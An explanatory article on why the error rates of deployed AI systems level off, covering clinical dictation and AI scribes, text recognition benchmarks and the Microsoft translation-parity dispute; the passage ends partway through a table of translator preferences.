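# Why error rates of deployed AI systems stop falling, and what this means for unsupervised use

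## What an error rate counts and how it can stop falling

Dictation software, text recognition and machine translation are among the oldest AI systems in everyday use. Dictation software turns speech into text, and doctors have used it for decades to write patient notes. Text recognition, or optical character recognition (OCR), turns a picture of a page into characters that a computer can search and edit, and libraries run it on millions of scanned pages. Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. A person can check the output of all three against the original, though this takes work, so these systems are unusually good for studying errors.

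Developers have rebuilt all three more than once, most recently around large neural networks, and published studies still find mistakes in the output. The share of a mature system's outputs that are still wrong is its *residual error rate*. A *plateau* is a period in which a measured error rate stays roughly level even though developers keep improving the system. Plateaus matter most for *unsupervised use*, in which no person checks each output before it takes effect. An error rate that is tolerable in letters a secretary proofreads would be alarming in dosage instructions sent straight to a pharmacy. A middle option is *abstention*, in which the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system handles itself.

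### Counting errors

Scoring an output requires a *reference answer*: the transcript, text or translation that the evaluator treats as correct. A program lines up the two texts using the fewest possible edits and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the reference answer, the *word error rate* is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The *character error rate* applies the same formula to characters, spaces included.

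If a doctor says "the patient has no known allergies" and the software writes "the patient has known allergies", one of the six words is missing, so the word error rate is 17%. The character error rate is 9%, because three of the 34 characters are missing (two letters and a space). If the software had instead written "the patients has no known allergies", the word error rate would still be 17%, even though the extra "s" is only a typo and the missing "no" reverses the meaning of the note. The formula gives every error the same weight. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) illustrates this limitation with similar pairs.

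An error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, point out that a rate of 9% on a message of eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text. They streamed the same recordings to eleven dictation systems. Zoom's system and one of OpenAI's had nearly the same error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%, on messages that one speaker read in a quiet room. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's system left words out.

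The error rate also depends on the convention used to calculate it. Inserted words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%, and some evaluators change the denominator to avoid this. OCR-D, a project on text recognition for historical prints, divides by the number of errors plus the number of correct units. If the software reads a three-word line correctly but adds three invented words after it, the usual formula gives 100% and OCR-D's gives 50%. Gerber, Clausner and colleagues warn that differences between evaluation tools often make even common error rates impossible to compare directly.

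A further difficulty with translation is that most sentences have many good translations. Evaluators either measure how much the output overlaps with one or more reference translations or ask reviewers to mark errors. Reviewers need a *grading standard*, a rule for deciding whether a discrepancy counts as an error. Dictation also requires deciding what counts as an error. Mansoor and colleagues prepared two reference answers for their English recordings, one with the text the speaker meant to send and one with the words the speaker actually said, including slips and repetitions. The two differ in 4.2% of words, so a system that transcribes every sound faithfully scores lower against the first than against the second.

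What an error rate means also depends on the unit being counted. If 1% of pages contain an error and errors are independent, the chance that a 100-page document is error-free is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such documents contain at least one error. If 1% of words are wrong instead, a 300-word page has three errors on average, and about 95% of pages have at least one. For 99% of 100-page documents to be error-free, only about one page in 10,000 can contain an error.

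Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Bad scans and mumbling speakers come in runs, so the same number of faulty pages is concentrated in fewer documents. OCR-D reports its rates page by page because historical prints mix simple pages with very difficult ones, and a single figure for the whole document would hide the difference.

### Three kinds of plateau

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces the word "plateau" to psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter's 1899 study of people learning telegraphic code. The learners stopped improving for a while as they moved from single letters to words and then phrases, then improved again. A level stretch on a chart of error rates can be a true floor, a decline too slow to see, or an average that stays level because the cases are getting harder.

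The usual description of how error falls with experience makes the first two easier to tell apart, at least on paper:

E(n) = E_floor + A n^(-b)

Here n is the amount of whatever improves the system, most often the number of training examples, and E(n) is the error rate at that amount. E_floor is the error rate that E(n) approaches as n grows without limit. The remaining term, A n^(-b), is the part of the error rate that increasing n can reduce. A is the size of this part at n = 1, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks, so multiplying n by ten multiplies this part by 10^(-b).

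When the exponent b is small, the error rate falls very slowly as data is added. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained neural networks on increasingly large portions of the same data and measured the error each time. For speech recognition, they found that b was about 0.30, so ten times the data halves the removable error. For translation between German and English, they projected a b of about 0.13, which means that halving the removable error takes roughly 200 times the data. At that rate, doubling the training data would lower a translation system's error rate from 4.0% to about 3.7%, even with no floor. On ordinary axes, a decline this slow looks as if it has stopped. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, therefore advise plotting the amount of data on a logarithmic scale. If both axes are logarithmic,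 the error rate follows a straight line when there is no floor and a curve when there is one.

A true floor, by contrast, is an error rate that increasing n will not lower. Hestness and colleagues expected most real applications to have one, but they did not reach it in any they tested and could confirm it only on toy problems. They did see smaller speech models run out of capacity. One with 1.7 million adjustable parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of training audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger models kept improving. Anyone who tested only the smallest model would have seen a real plateau, but would have been wrong to take it as the floor for speech recognition.

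The floor at which error stops falling depends on both the data and the method. In the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), a fixed amount of data makes error level off above the final floor, however much computing power is used, and more data lowers that temporary floor. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) fits the curve above to 1,648 sets of results from 18 datasets. The median fitted floor was 0.11 for random forests and 0.21 for boosted trees, on error scales where 0 is perfect, so neither figure can be a property of the data alone.

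Fitting the curve is not a reliable way to estimate E_floor, mostly because records are too short. The table compares two invented systems, one with a floor of 2% (E = 2 + 4n^(-0.3)) and one with no floor (E = 6n^(-0.176)).

| n | Error rate with a 2% floor | Error rate with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00% | 6.00% |
| 3 | 4.88% | 4.95% |
| 10 | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.78% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.06% | 0.53% |

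The curves are nearly the same over a tenfold range, although one system will end up with roughly a quarter of the other's errors. At these error rates, a test on 10,000 words has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, three times the gap at n = 3, so an evaluator with one such test at each stage could not tell the systems apart.

Real data have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published series of training runs for language models and looked for curves that matched the measurements at least as well as the standard fit did. When these curves were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same score differed by factors of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting explains only some of that spread. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor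 of about 75. A change in the floor can be offset by a change in the exponent, and vice versa. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits results from six language models and finds that leaving out the floor changes the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two.

These are controlled experiments in which n is known exactly. Public evidence about a deployed product typically comes from scattered studies done in different years with different speakers or documents, and nobody outside the company knows n. Using the curve to forecast error rates by date also requires guessing how fast n will grow. Viering and Loog consider the formula only a good candidate, and they cite a comparison on 121 datasets in which a curve with exponential decline had the lowest error in 64 cases and the formula above in 13.

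The remaining kind of plateau comes from a change in *case mix*, the proportion of easy and hard inputs a system receives, rather than from the shape of the curve. Imagine dictation software with an error rate of 2% on easy recordings and 10% on hard ones, where 10% of recordings are hard. The average is 2.8%. A new version halves both rates, to 1% and 5%. Pleased with the improvement, users start dictating in corridors and cars, and the share of hard recordings rises to 45%. The average is 2.8% again, although the software now makes half as many errors on any given kind of recording. The average can also fall without any improvement in the system if users send it easier work. Only separate rates for each kind of input, or a fixed test set, would show whether the system itself had improved.

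### What a measured error is made of

Telling a floor from a slow decline still leaves open what holds the rate up. A simple account divides the measured error into four parts:

measured error ≈ missing information + rare cases not yet learned + distribution shift + mistakes in measurement

*Missing information* means that the input does not determine the answer. If a cough covers the end of a word, the recording may fit "fifteen" and "fifty" equally well. The *irreducible error* is the error that would remain even for the best possible system given the same input.

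Many kinds of input, such as unusual surnames, old typefaces or rarely prescribed drugs, are each rare but together form a sizeable share of use. Engineers call these rare cases the *long tail*. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives a slow decline of the kind described above from such a distribution of cases.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs developers used to build or test a system and those it receives in use. It can happen when the mix of cases changes, for example, or when a clinic switches to a new template for its notes.

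*Mistakes in measurement* include inconsistent grading and *label noise*, which means mistakes in the reference answers of a test set or in the labels of training data. If 1% of the words in a reference transcript are wrong, a flawless system will have a measured word error rate of about 1%. This part of the error rate can also be negative, because an evaluator who prepares the reference answer by correcting the system's own output will overlook some errors and so measure too low a rate.

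The fitted E_floor and the irreducible error are therefore different quantities. Hestness and colleagues list mislabelled samples among the likely causes of a floor, but nothing inherent in speech or language prevents people from correcting a faulty test set.

Each part predicts a different remedy:

| Part of the measured error | What should lower it | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A better microphone or scan; access to the patient's record | More training on the same kind of input |
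| Rare cases not yet learned | More examples of those cases; a larger system | A second transcription of the test set |
| Distribution shift | Training on current inputs; limits on where the system is used | More examples of the old inputs |
| Mistakes in measurement | Corrected reference answers; one grading standard | A better system |

The parts of the formula overlap, so adding them is a simplification. A drug that came onto the market last month is both a rare case and a shift, and if the speaker mumbles its name, information is missing too. Label noise in training data is even harder to separate, because it can teach a system errors that an accurate test set then correctly counts. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) attributes the drop in a model's performance on new data to three sources: more cases that are hard but familiar,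 a changed relation between input and correct answer, and cases that were rare or absent in training. The third source is also the long tail, so an analyst has to decide whether to count those errors under shift or under rare cases.

The shape of an error curve is weak evidence about why it flattened, because Novikov shows that three quite different mechanisms produce learning curves of the same shape. Trying the remedies is more informative. An evaluator can correct the reference answers and score the old output again. If the error rate drops, mistakes in the test set caused part of the plateau. The evaluator can also give the same recordings to careful human listeners. If they recover a word that the software missed, the recording contained enough information to identify it. That information may be missing for words the listeners also miss, although a system that hears better than people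 could still recover them.

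## Clinical dictation and AI-written notes, 2003 to 2026

In a 2003 experiment, dictation software got 6.4% of the words in pathology reports wrong. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) found 7.4 errors per 100 words in notes that doctors dictated in 2016. These figures don't establish a plateau, because they come from different doctors, different kinds of text and different ways of counting. The software could have improved a great deal in between even though the measured error rate didn't fall.

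### Early dictation software

*A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2003 experiment that Al-Aynati and Chorneyko ran in Canada. They gave IBM's ViaVoice program a dictionary of pathology terms and compared it with human transcription on 206 reports. The software was 93.6% accurate and the human transcription 99.6%, so the software made 16 times as many errors.

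Other trials from those years gave very different results. In 2001, two emergency doctors dictated 47 patient charts into version 4 of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a rival program, which was 98.5% accurate. In 2000, twelve physicians had tried version 3 out of the box, and it got 14% to 15% of words wrong. Differences in the doctors, texts and preparation are a much more likely explanation for this gap than a single upgrade that removed nine tenths of Dragon's errors. Because these early error rates range from 1.5% to 15%, a reader can find almost any trend up to 2016 by choosing a different starting point.

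Later reviews also found widely varying results. Hodgson and Coiera's 2016 review reported accuracies from 88.9% to 96.0%, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation*. In 2025 Ng and colleagues reviewed 29 articles. The results were mixed, according to *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026), with many articles reporting faster and more complete documentation and others reporting extra editing work and trouble with specialist terms and accented speech. An average over such studies would depend mostly on which ones the reviewers included.

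### From the software's draft to the signed note

Zhou's team followed 217 notes from recording to the physician's signature: 75 discharge summaries, 83 office notes and 59 surgical reports. The notes came from 144 physicians at two health systems, one in Boston and one in Colorado. Both used the same dictation service from Nuance, the maker of Dragon. The service's software produced a draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result.

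To produce the reference answer, a pharmacy or medical student transcribed each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and the team checked the content against the patient's medical record. Two annotators then marked the errors at every stage, and two practising physicians judged which were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care. One draft replaced Rapamune, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose. Another changed "the patient disagreed" to "the patient did agree".

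| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 96.3% | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 58.1% | 14.7% |
| After the signing physician | 0.3 | 42.4% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed about 94% of all errors and 91% of the clinically significant ones. The physicians then removed 29% of the remaining errors, including about half of the clinically significant ones, which fell from 41 to 21. One signed note still described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they type a row of question marks so that the physician can fill it in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that some physicians do not review their notes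 thoroughly, if at all.

The 0.3% figure is therefore the residual error rate of two people and a program working together. It is close to the 0.45 errors per 100 words that the same group had found in typed notes. The draft figures are the relevant ones for unsupervised use, and nearly two thirds of draft notes had at least one error that could affect care.

The signed notes also show that converting a rate per word into a rate per note can be misleading. Errors appeared in 42.4% of the notes, well below the share expected if every word had an independent 0.3% chance of being wrong. The recordings averaged 507 words, so the chance of an error-free note would then be 0.997^507, or about 22%, and about 78% of notes would contain an error. The notes ranged from 59 to 1,911 words, but allowing for a spread like this only lowers the expected share to about 70%. Most of the gap arises because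 errors were concentrated in some notes, with the 92 faulty notes averaging 3.6 errors each.

Clinically significant errors were hardly clustered in particular notes. If the 21 remaining errors had been distributed at random, about 9% of notes would have had at least one, and 7.8% did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital could not eliminate its serious errors by finding a few very bad notes.

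The rates are less exact than they look. On a subset of 33 notes, each annotator missed about 22% of the errors that the other had marked, though most of these were minor changes to ordinary words. The team defined a deletion as "one or more" missing words, so a draft that drops three drugs from a list of allergies has one error, compared with three under the word error rate. The students also used the transcriptionist's version as a guide when preparing the reference answers, which may have made the two later stages look better than they were.

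In Zhou's sample, drafts averaged an error rate of 8.9% for discharge summaries and 6.1% for reports on operations. Surgeons' drafts averaged 6.0% and those of other specialists 8.1%. So within one dictation service, in one year, error rates differed more between kinds of note than they appear to have changed over the 13 years between the 2003 study and Zhou's.

### Current systems on identical recordings

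A group at King's College London has come closer to a fair comparison by giving every system the same recordings. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (2025), O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues tested ten systems on 200 orthodontic records. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (2026), they tested eight on 100 published surgical case reports, which one person read aloud in a controlled environment. The table gives median word error rates for the six products that appear in both studies.

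| System | Orthodontic records, 2025 | Surgical case reports, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon Medical One | 24.1% | 12.8% |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Whisper | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT4oTranscribe | 5.1% | 9.3% |

In tests a year apart, Dragon Medical One's error rate halved while that of GPT4oTranscribe, OpenAI's transcription model, nearly doubled, so neither product's results alone show whether dictation improved. Some of the companies may have updated their products between the tests, but the change of text, from orthodontic records to surgical reports, is a more obvious explanation. Orthodontists use words such as "buccally" (towards the cheek) and "palatally" (towards the palate), which came out as "broccoli" and "politically". Dragon's error rate on clinical terms was 29.9% for the orthodontic records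 and 10.7% for the surgical reports. Its rate on ordinary words also fell, from 26.2% to 14.6%, so clinical vocabulary explains only part of the difference.

We learn more from comparing systems than from comparing years. In both studies, the best results came from an experimental setup that used a large language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, to correct GPT4oTranscribe's output. Its median word error rate was 3.7% on the orthodontic records and 4.1% on the surgical reports. The surgical figure is less than a third of the rate for Dragon Medical One, a current product from the same company that supplied the hospitals in Zhou's study. Dragon's higher rate therefore can't be due to a limit that the recordings impose on every system.

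Serious errors were harder to remove. In the surgical study, O'Kane and colleagues looked for errors that change the clinical meaning in a way a reader would not notice at once. At least one such error appeared in 68% of Dragon's transcripts and 53% of GPT4oTranscribe's. After the language model GPT-5 corrected GPT4oTranscribe's transcripts, 30% still had a serious error. GPT-5 resolved 51 of the 89 serious errors but introduced four new ones, including "malignant" where the speaker had said "malformation". It did well when the surrounding text indicated the right word. For example, it replaced a garbled drug name with flucloxacillin because the report concerned an infection treated with that antibiotic. It did not correct a transcript that had 6% instead of 60%, where nothing in the text revealed the mistake.

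Dragon's 68% is close to the 63.6% of drafts with a clinically significant error in 2016, but this is weak evidence of a plateau because the two figures are not directly comparable. Zhou's notes were about 50% longer, and her physicians also counted errors that a reader would spot immediately. The surgical test was also unusually easy, with one speaker and no background noise, and the language model's training data may have included the published case reports. O'Kane and colleagues expect higher error rates in a busy clinic.

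No published study seems to have run an engine from 2003 or 2016 and a current one on the same recordings, so nobody can say how much of the similarity between the old and new figures is due to the software and how much to harder tests. The King's College group has put the data from both of its studies in an open archive, which should make such a comparison easier.

Meanwhile, reviews still cite old figures. In *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) conclude that accuracy is still too low for unsupervised use, based partly on Zhou's 7.4%. They may well be right, but a measurement from 2016 is poor evidence about software in 2026. If each new review repeats the same number, the error rate will seem constant however much the software changes.

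### From dictation to conversation

Many doctors no longer dictate their notes. Instead, an *ambient scribe* records the consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note, which the doctor is supposed to check. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a rollout to more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider.

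Conversation is harder to transcribe than dictation because doctors and patients interrupt each other and rarely face the microphone. Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden*, cite a test of commercial engines on simulated consultations. The word error rate was 35% or higher, even though the speakers sat in front of a microphone in near-ideal conditions. Van Buchem and colleagues (2021), in *The digital scribe in clinical practice*, found rates between 38% and 65% in four studies that used existing engines. The best published system had a rate of 18%. DeepScribe, which sells an ambient scribe, supplied a figure of 14.1% from its own unpublished data.

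Recent results on simulated consultations are far better. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, published in March 2026, tested Google's NotebookLM on conversations between medical students and people playing patients. The average word error rate was 3.3%, about a tenth of the rate for commercial engines in the test that Quiroz and colleagues cite. The exact ratio is unreliable because the scripts, speakers and scoring rules were different. But both tests used simulated consultations, and only an extraordinary difference in difficulty could explain so large a gap if the software had not improved. For conversation, at least, the claim that error rates have not fallen looks wrong.

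Each conversation still had about 19 errors that changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms accounted for about one in seven word errors but three in seven of those that changed meaning. NotebookLM also attributed 2.2% of words to the wrong speaker, which matters when one person is describing symptoms and the other is suggesting a diagnosis.

Results from real homes and clinics may be much worse than results from simulations. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zolnoori and colleagues of patients talking to nurses in home health care. Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 33% for White patients and 50% for Black patients. OpenAI's Whisper had rates of 72% and 75%. There is no comparable result for the newest systems, so it is unclear how much of the progress on simulated consultations carries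 over to real ones.

### AI-written notes and human notes

An ambient scribe transcribes a conversation, then uses a language model to write a note from the transcript. The note leaves out most of what was said, so counting missing words doesn't measure its quality, and the model can misstate something that was transcribed correctly. Evaluators therefore usually rate whole notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and brevity. These ratings cannot be converted into errors per 100 words, so the results for dictation and scribes cannot be plotted as a single curve.

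*A comparative analysis of AI scribes* (April 2026) found that commercial AI scribes produced notes comparable to or better than human-written ones in simulated consultations. Both kinds of note contained invented content, so human-written notes are not safe reference answers either. *Application of artificial intelligence tools* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that AI-generated notes were at least comparable in quality to notes clinicians wrote by hand. When clinicians reviewed and edited AI drafts, documentation time fell by 0.72 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

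Trials in routine care have measured time more than errors. Kaiser Permanente estimated that it had saved 15,700 hours, about a minute per visit. Schwabe and colleagues observed 52 nurses in German care homes before and after the homes introduced voize, a phone app for dictating records, and found that documentation took 15 minutes less per morning shift. The company that sells voize employed the observers. The nurses reviewed and approved each entry, and the main outcome was documentation time, not the accuracy of the records.

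Doctors who use AI scribes report both better notes and frequent errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, included 141 users of ambient scribes. Of these, 55% rated the output as better than their standard notes, but 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. These findings are compatible because the notes that tired doctors type between appointments also contain mistakes and omissions. The survey figures are based on doctors' impressions and include only the errors they noticed.

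Patients have noticed other errors. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people reported errors in their records to its local branches. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people volunteered. One patient, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction. Another, who has a communication disability, did not recognise the consultation in the notes. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the content for accuracy.

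In August 2026 the press reported Healthwatch's warning. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on a report in the *Guardian*, states that 27 different scribes are in use across the health service in England. In one case a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", so the note recorded damage typical of multiple sclerosis. In another, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Both mistakes resemble those in the dictated notes of 2016, where a missing or wrong word also reversed a finding or changed a drug.

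The Healthwatch accounts can't provide an error rate, because people volunteered them and nobody knows how many notes the scribes had written. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. The accounts do show that some serious errors get past the clinician who is meant to catch them, as 21 did in Zhou's signed notes. Ambient scribes also remove the professional transcriptionist, who caught most of the errors in those notes, so the clinician is usually the only person who checks.

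## Whether text recognition and machine translation have stopped improving

Progress is easier to follow in text recognition than in clinical dictation because researchers have reused some of the same test pages for years. Error rates on those pages have fallen greatly. Machine translation is harder to judge because evaluators keep changing the texts, languages and graders.

### From clean print to handwriting

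By the mid-1990s, the best commercial programs read about 99% of characters correctly on clean modern pages, which left around 20 errors on a page of 2,000 characters.

Old newspapers were much harder for text recognition. *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (Tanner, Muñoz and Ros, 2009) found that 83.6% of characters and 78% of words were correct in the British Library's scans of 19th-century newspapers. If each character had an independent 83.6% chance of being right, only about 41% of five-letter words would be correct (0.836^5), so the errors must have been concentrated in badly damaged words and passages. The paper also found that 68.4% of words were correct, excluding words such as "the" and "of", which people rarely search for.

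Springmann and Lüdeling (2017) got better results on even older print in *OCR of historical printings with an application to building diachronic corpora*. They trained a neural network on transcribed pages from books printed between 1487 and 1870, then tested it on other pages. Depending on the book, it read between 94% and more than 99% of characters correctly, and between 76% and 97% of words. The two studies don't form a trend, because one covers newspapers and the other covers books whose typefaces the network had been trained on. But they suggest that old print can be read with fewer errors than in the newspaper scans.

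Error rates have fallen most clearly in handwriting recognition. The IAM database, which researchers have used since around 2000, contains English sentences that several hundred volunteers copied out by hand. Graves and colleagues reported a character error rate of 18.2% on it in 2009. Li and colleagues reported 2.9% in 2021 with *TrOCR*, a model with a design borrowed from large language models. Research groups don't all divide the database into training and test pages in the same way, but this could hardly explain a sixfold drop. However, the volunteers wrote modern English on clean paper, so the result is weak evidence of how well such models read a doctor's handwriting or a 17th-century letter.

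### How OmniDocBench scores a page

Current systems try to reproduce the whole page, including its tables, formulas and layout, a task that researchers call *document parsing*. The most widely reported test is OmniDocBench, a collection of varied pages with reference answers. *MinerU2.5* (2025) gives the formula for its overall score:

Overall = [(1 − text edit distance) × 100 + table score + formula score] / 3

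The text edit distance is close to a character error rate, but it runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The table score compares the structure of a table and the contents of its cells. The formula score compares formulas as they look on the page, because different code can produce the same formula.

*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model with a text edit distance of 0.031, a table score of 95.11 and a formula score of 98.50. These count equally towards its overall score, which works out to about 96.8. Ordinary text therefore makes up only a third of the score, however much of the page it fills, so the score isn't the percentage of pages or characters that are correct. The score also leaves out reading order, which evaluators report separately. The model's edit distance for reading order is 0.122, so it is much better at reading blocks of text than at putting them in the right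 order.

The next table gives overall scores from the Xiaomi report for the current version of OmniDocBench and for two tests that use photographs or rescans of its pages. A dash means the report gives no score.

| System | OmniDocBench 1.6 | Real5-OmniDocBench | Wild-OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 94.18 | 85.54 | – |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 94.93 | 92.05 | 84.64 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.33 | 93.19 | 87.36 |
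| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.75 | 88.94 | 87.33 |
| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 92.29 | 87.91 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 96.83 | 95.24 | 87.94 |
| TeleOCR | 96.87 | – | 88.53 |

The rows for the three versions of PaddleOCR-VL are the most useful because they show one product improving on fixed tests. Its shortfall from a perfect score fell from 5.8 points to 3.7 on OmniDocBench 1.6, and from 14.5 to 6.8 on Real5-OmniDocBench. But DeepSeek-OCR's successor scored 73.0 on Real5-OmniDocBench, down from the original's 74.0.

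### Why the scores depend on the test

Scores from different versions of OmniDocBench should not be joined into one curve. For the version used in *MinerU2.5*, the maintainers added 374 pages, replaced blurry images of notes and newspapers with sharper ones, and changed how the scoring program matches output to reference answers.

The test changed again in 2026. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) explains that the leading systems' scores had converged on version 1.5, which contained almost no hard pages. The scoring was also unfair, because a system that transcribed a formula of several lines perfectly could drop from full marks to nearly zero if it split the formula into more blocks than the reference answer did. Version 1.6 has more forgiving matching and a new set of hard pages. According to *P2TPO* (2026), it has 1,651 pages, including all 1,355 from version 1.5.

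Harder pages lower benchmark scores, while fairer matching raises them. The PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 paper reports a score of 94.5 for its model on version 1.5 of the benchmark. The same model scores 94.93 on version 1.6, so a chart that ignored the change of version would show progress when the model had not improved.

Systems of the same generation score much lower on other tests. OvisOCR2 scores 96.58 on OmniDocBench 1.6 but 75.06 on PureDocBench, which pairs clean and degraded images, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). The larger model in *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) scores 87.6% on olmOCR-Bench and 74.3% on ParseBench. These tests count different things, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean more errors, but they make 96.8 weak evidence that document parsing is nearly solved.

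Wild-OmniDocBench allows a fairer comparison. It consists of 1,350 photographs of pages from OmniDocBench 1.5, with glare, blur, uneven light and distorted perspective. The text is familiar and does not include the hard pages added later, but the best score still falls from 96.87 to 88.53. TeleOCR, which holds both records, has a text edit distance of 0.027 on OmniDocBench 1.6 and 0.117 on the photographs, more than four times as high.

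The best systems score within about a point of each other on the photographs. They may have reached a floor because glare and blur have destroyed some of the text, or developers may have trained them on too few bad photographs. Asking people to read the same images would help separate the two explanations. Results on Real5-OmniDocBench, which also uses pages recaptured under five conditions such as skew and uneven light, give some reason to suspect the training. Xiaomi-OCR-0 scores 95.24 there, about ten points more than the first PaddleOCR-VL.

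A score can also level off because the developers stop trying to raise it. Infinity-Parser2 describes a loop in which the developers test the model, sort its failures by type, collect new documents of the same types and train again, until the gains on their benchmarks become negligible. They keep the benchmark pages out of the training data, but the benchmarks still determine which weaknesses they work on. The model may improve more slowly on kinds of documents that no benchmark covers.

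### From garbled characters to invented text

Older programs recognised the shapes of characters, and their errors were usually easy to spot. They read "the" as "tbe" or "modern" as "modem". A spellchecker catches the first, and a reader will usually notice the second from context.

Most current systems combine image analysis with a language model that transcribes the page piece by piece, predicting each piece from the image and the text so far. Where the image is unclear, the model can supply a word or a whole sentence that fits the context but isn't on the page. It can also repeat or skip passages. The Xiaomi report warns that a single model can produce plausible but incorrect transcriptions, and that these errors can enter training data when developers use models to label it.

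Suppose a ledger entry reads "paid £318 for timber". An old program might produce "pa1d £3l8 for tirnber", with three visible errors. A new one might produce "paid £378 for timber". The second version has a lower error rate but is much more dangerous, because only someone who checks the original can tell it is wrong.

Running the program again may not reveal an error, because repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. For this reason, the Xiaomi team measures how often its model gives the same answer to the same image only as a sign of stability. To label its training data, the team compares the answers of eight different models. This catches more errors, though the models can share a mistake.

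Omissions are even harder to notice, because a missing paragraph leaves no text for a reader to question. *P2TPO* therefore counts them separately from other errors. One measure is the share of blocks, such as paragraphs or tables, that are missing, and another is the share of characters missing from the blocks the system found.

Some of the remaining errors can be corrected. *OCR-EDR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a transcription of formulas or text back into an image, compares this with the original and corrects the differences. In a test on real output from three systems, the program repaired 86% of the faulty transcriptions. On 4,760 blocks of ordinary text, it lowered the average edit distance for all four systems tested and made fewer than 0.5% of blocks worse.

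The first systems had therefore missed information that was in the image. But the 86% probably overstates how much is recoverable in general, because Zhao and colleagues kept disputed cases only if reviewers could work out the correct text. As in dictation, a tiny error can also be serious. A dropped minus sign barely changes a page's score but reverses the meaning of a formula.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

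In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Hassan, Aue and colleagues set out the evidence in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They used about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 contest for translation systems at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowd workers scored machine and human translations one sentence at a time. The team defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, so noisier scoring makes parity easier to reach.

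Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* In their study, professional translators compared Microsoft's output with a human translation without knowing which was which. Half of the comparisons were of single sentences and half were of whole documents.

| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
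| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

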